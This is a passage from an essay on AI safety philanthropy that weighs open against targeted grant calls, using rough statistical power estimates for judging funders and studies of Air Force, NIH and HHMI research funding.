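With 141 grants, a fund would expect about three successes at the lower rate and six at the higher, a difference that luck could easily hide. If each grant succeeds or fails independently, the chance of exactly four successes is 16% at the lower rate and 15% at the higher, so a count of four would be almost no evidence of which rate was correct.

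Among 820 grants, the expected number of successes is about 16 at the lower rate and 33 at the higher rate. An evaluator could decide in advance to accept the higher rate if at least 24 grants succeeded and the lower rate otherwise. This rule would give the wrong answer less than 5% of the time, whichever rate was correct. The LTFF has therefore made enough grants for this test, but nobody has tracked enough of the results.

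In practice the test would be less precise. Several grants to the same person are not independent, because someone like Turner is likely to do well or badly on all of them. Outsiders also cannot trace the unnamed grantees. If they could follow three-quarters of the 820 grants, they would expect about 12 or 25 successes. They would also have to define a major success before looking at the results, or they could keep changing the definition until it favored their preferred funder.

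To compare open and targeted calls, an evaluator needs enough grants of both kinds. Even if 4% of the Alignment Project's grants become major successes, there is about a 9% chance that none of its first 60 will. Following all the LTFF's grants would not make the Alignment Project's result less uncertain.

The evaluator also has to consider cost. *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 234 grants by Manifund in 2025, worth about $6 million, and 226 public grants by Coefficient Giving, worth about $400 million. If each funder produced five equally valuable successes, Manifund would have achieved the same value for far less money. But a large grant can pay for a whole institute, so its successes may be much larger. Counting successes per dollar would therefore favour the small funder unless larger successes counted for more, and counting them per grant would favour the large funder.

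### What studies of science and innovation funding add

The closest evidence on open and targeted calls comes from the US Air Force. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2021), by Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong, studies its research awards to small companies. The Air Force specified the technology it wanted in its conventional competitions, and alongside these it began to run open competitions in which companies could propose anything they thought it might use.

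The researchers compared companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost. Winning an open award made a company more likely to raise venture capital and to sell technology to the military later. Winning a conventional award had neither effect, though it made a company more likely to win further awards from the same programme. Open competitions attracted newer, less established companies, but the researchers found evidence that this did not explain the whole difference.

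This result is encouraging for supporters of open calls, because the same organisation ran both kinds of competition and the study had a sound comparison group. But the Air Force could show that it valued a technology by buying it, and investors could judge whether it would sell. AI safety research often has no buyer, and commercial success may even be a warning sign if the work makes AI systems more powerful. The Air Force's requests may also have been unusually narrow, so the result is weaker evidence about a call as broad as the Alignment Project.

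In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers used NIH data to study how researchers responded to targeted funding opportunities. He found that it took a substantial amount of money to persuade a scientist to move even slightly away from their usual work. But targeted calls also seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

Myers's first finding probably applies better to the Alignment Project than to the LTFF. Professors who have spent 20 years on one subject have equipment, students and a reputation tied to it, so a small grant is unlikely to make them change subject. A recent graduate looking for a first research project has much less to give up. If so, targeted calls with large grants may suit established scientists, while a small fund could influence newcomers just by publishing a list of neglected problems.

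Another well-known study supports giving researchers freedom but is only indirectly relevant. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the NIH. The institute's scientists could change direction and had long, renewable appointments, and they produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. LTFF grantees also chose their own subjects, but many had to apply again after six months. The study therefore supports giving capable people more time and security, which an open call does not provide on its own.

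### Combining open and targeted calls

Many funders already combine open and targeted calls. Open Philanthropy gave priority to technical research within its 21 areas but expected to fund some outside them. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance named six subjects, accepted short applications at any time and promised to consider exceptional proposals on other subjects. This lets applicants propose something unexpected, but the word "exceptional" probably discourages newcomers who are unsure how good their ideas are.

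The governance call also left many projects for a fund like the LTFF to support. Coefficient Giving usually preferred to provide initial funding of $200,000 to $2 million a year, favoured researchers working with established institutions and thought other funders should ideally support smaller projects. An open fund for small grants and a foundation with targeted calls therefore need not often compete for the same applicants.

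A fund can also use open applications to learn what to request. EA Funds hopes the Transformative AI Fund's staff will issue targeted calls to fill the gaps they notice. The LTFF had similar plans, and in late 2024 one of its managers wanted to seek out projects on information security and on AI control, which limits the damage an untrustworthy AI can do. A few months later, Open Philanthropy made tests of AI control one of its favourite subjects. The LTFF does not appear to have issued a targeted call on either subject before it closed.

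Suppose an open fund receives 300 applications in a quarter, including 60 about interpretability and three about information security. If the staff think the two subjects are equally important, they could set aside $300,000 for a targeted call on information security. The call could help if security specialists don't know that the fund would support them. But if there are too few specialists, the fund may need to pay for training first, and if they earn much more in industry, it may have to offer more money.

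Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team already does something similar. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which trainees assess incoming proposals, talk to potential grantees about neglected work and draft sections of future targeted calls. Writing those sections usually requires a long literature review and many conversations with outside experts, which is a serious burden for a fund with two full-time evaluators.

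Some projects need more than an open or targeted call. Berger wrote that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants became possible only after its staff recruited a founder or helped create an organisation. The foundation closed its governance call partly to give staff more time to look for gaps themselves. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who might start ambitious AI safety projects. It also approved a grant of $160 million, more than four times what the LTFF gave away in its lifetime, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

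Staff who recruit founders still depend on their own contacts and ideas about what the field needs. An open form is an easy way to find people and projects they have missed, as long as someone has time to read the applications. A fund that ran targeted calls alongside its open form could also start to compare the two properly. The same evaluators would score both groups of applicants before any results were known, then follow the people they funded and those they narrowly rejected for the next few years.
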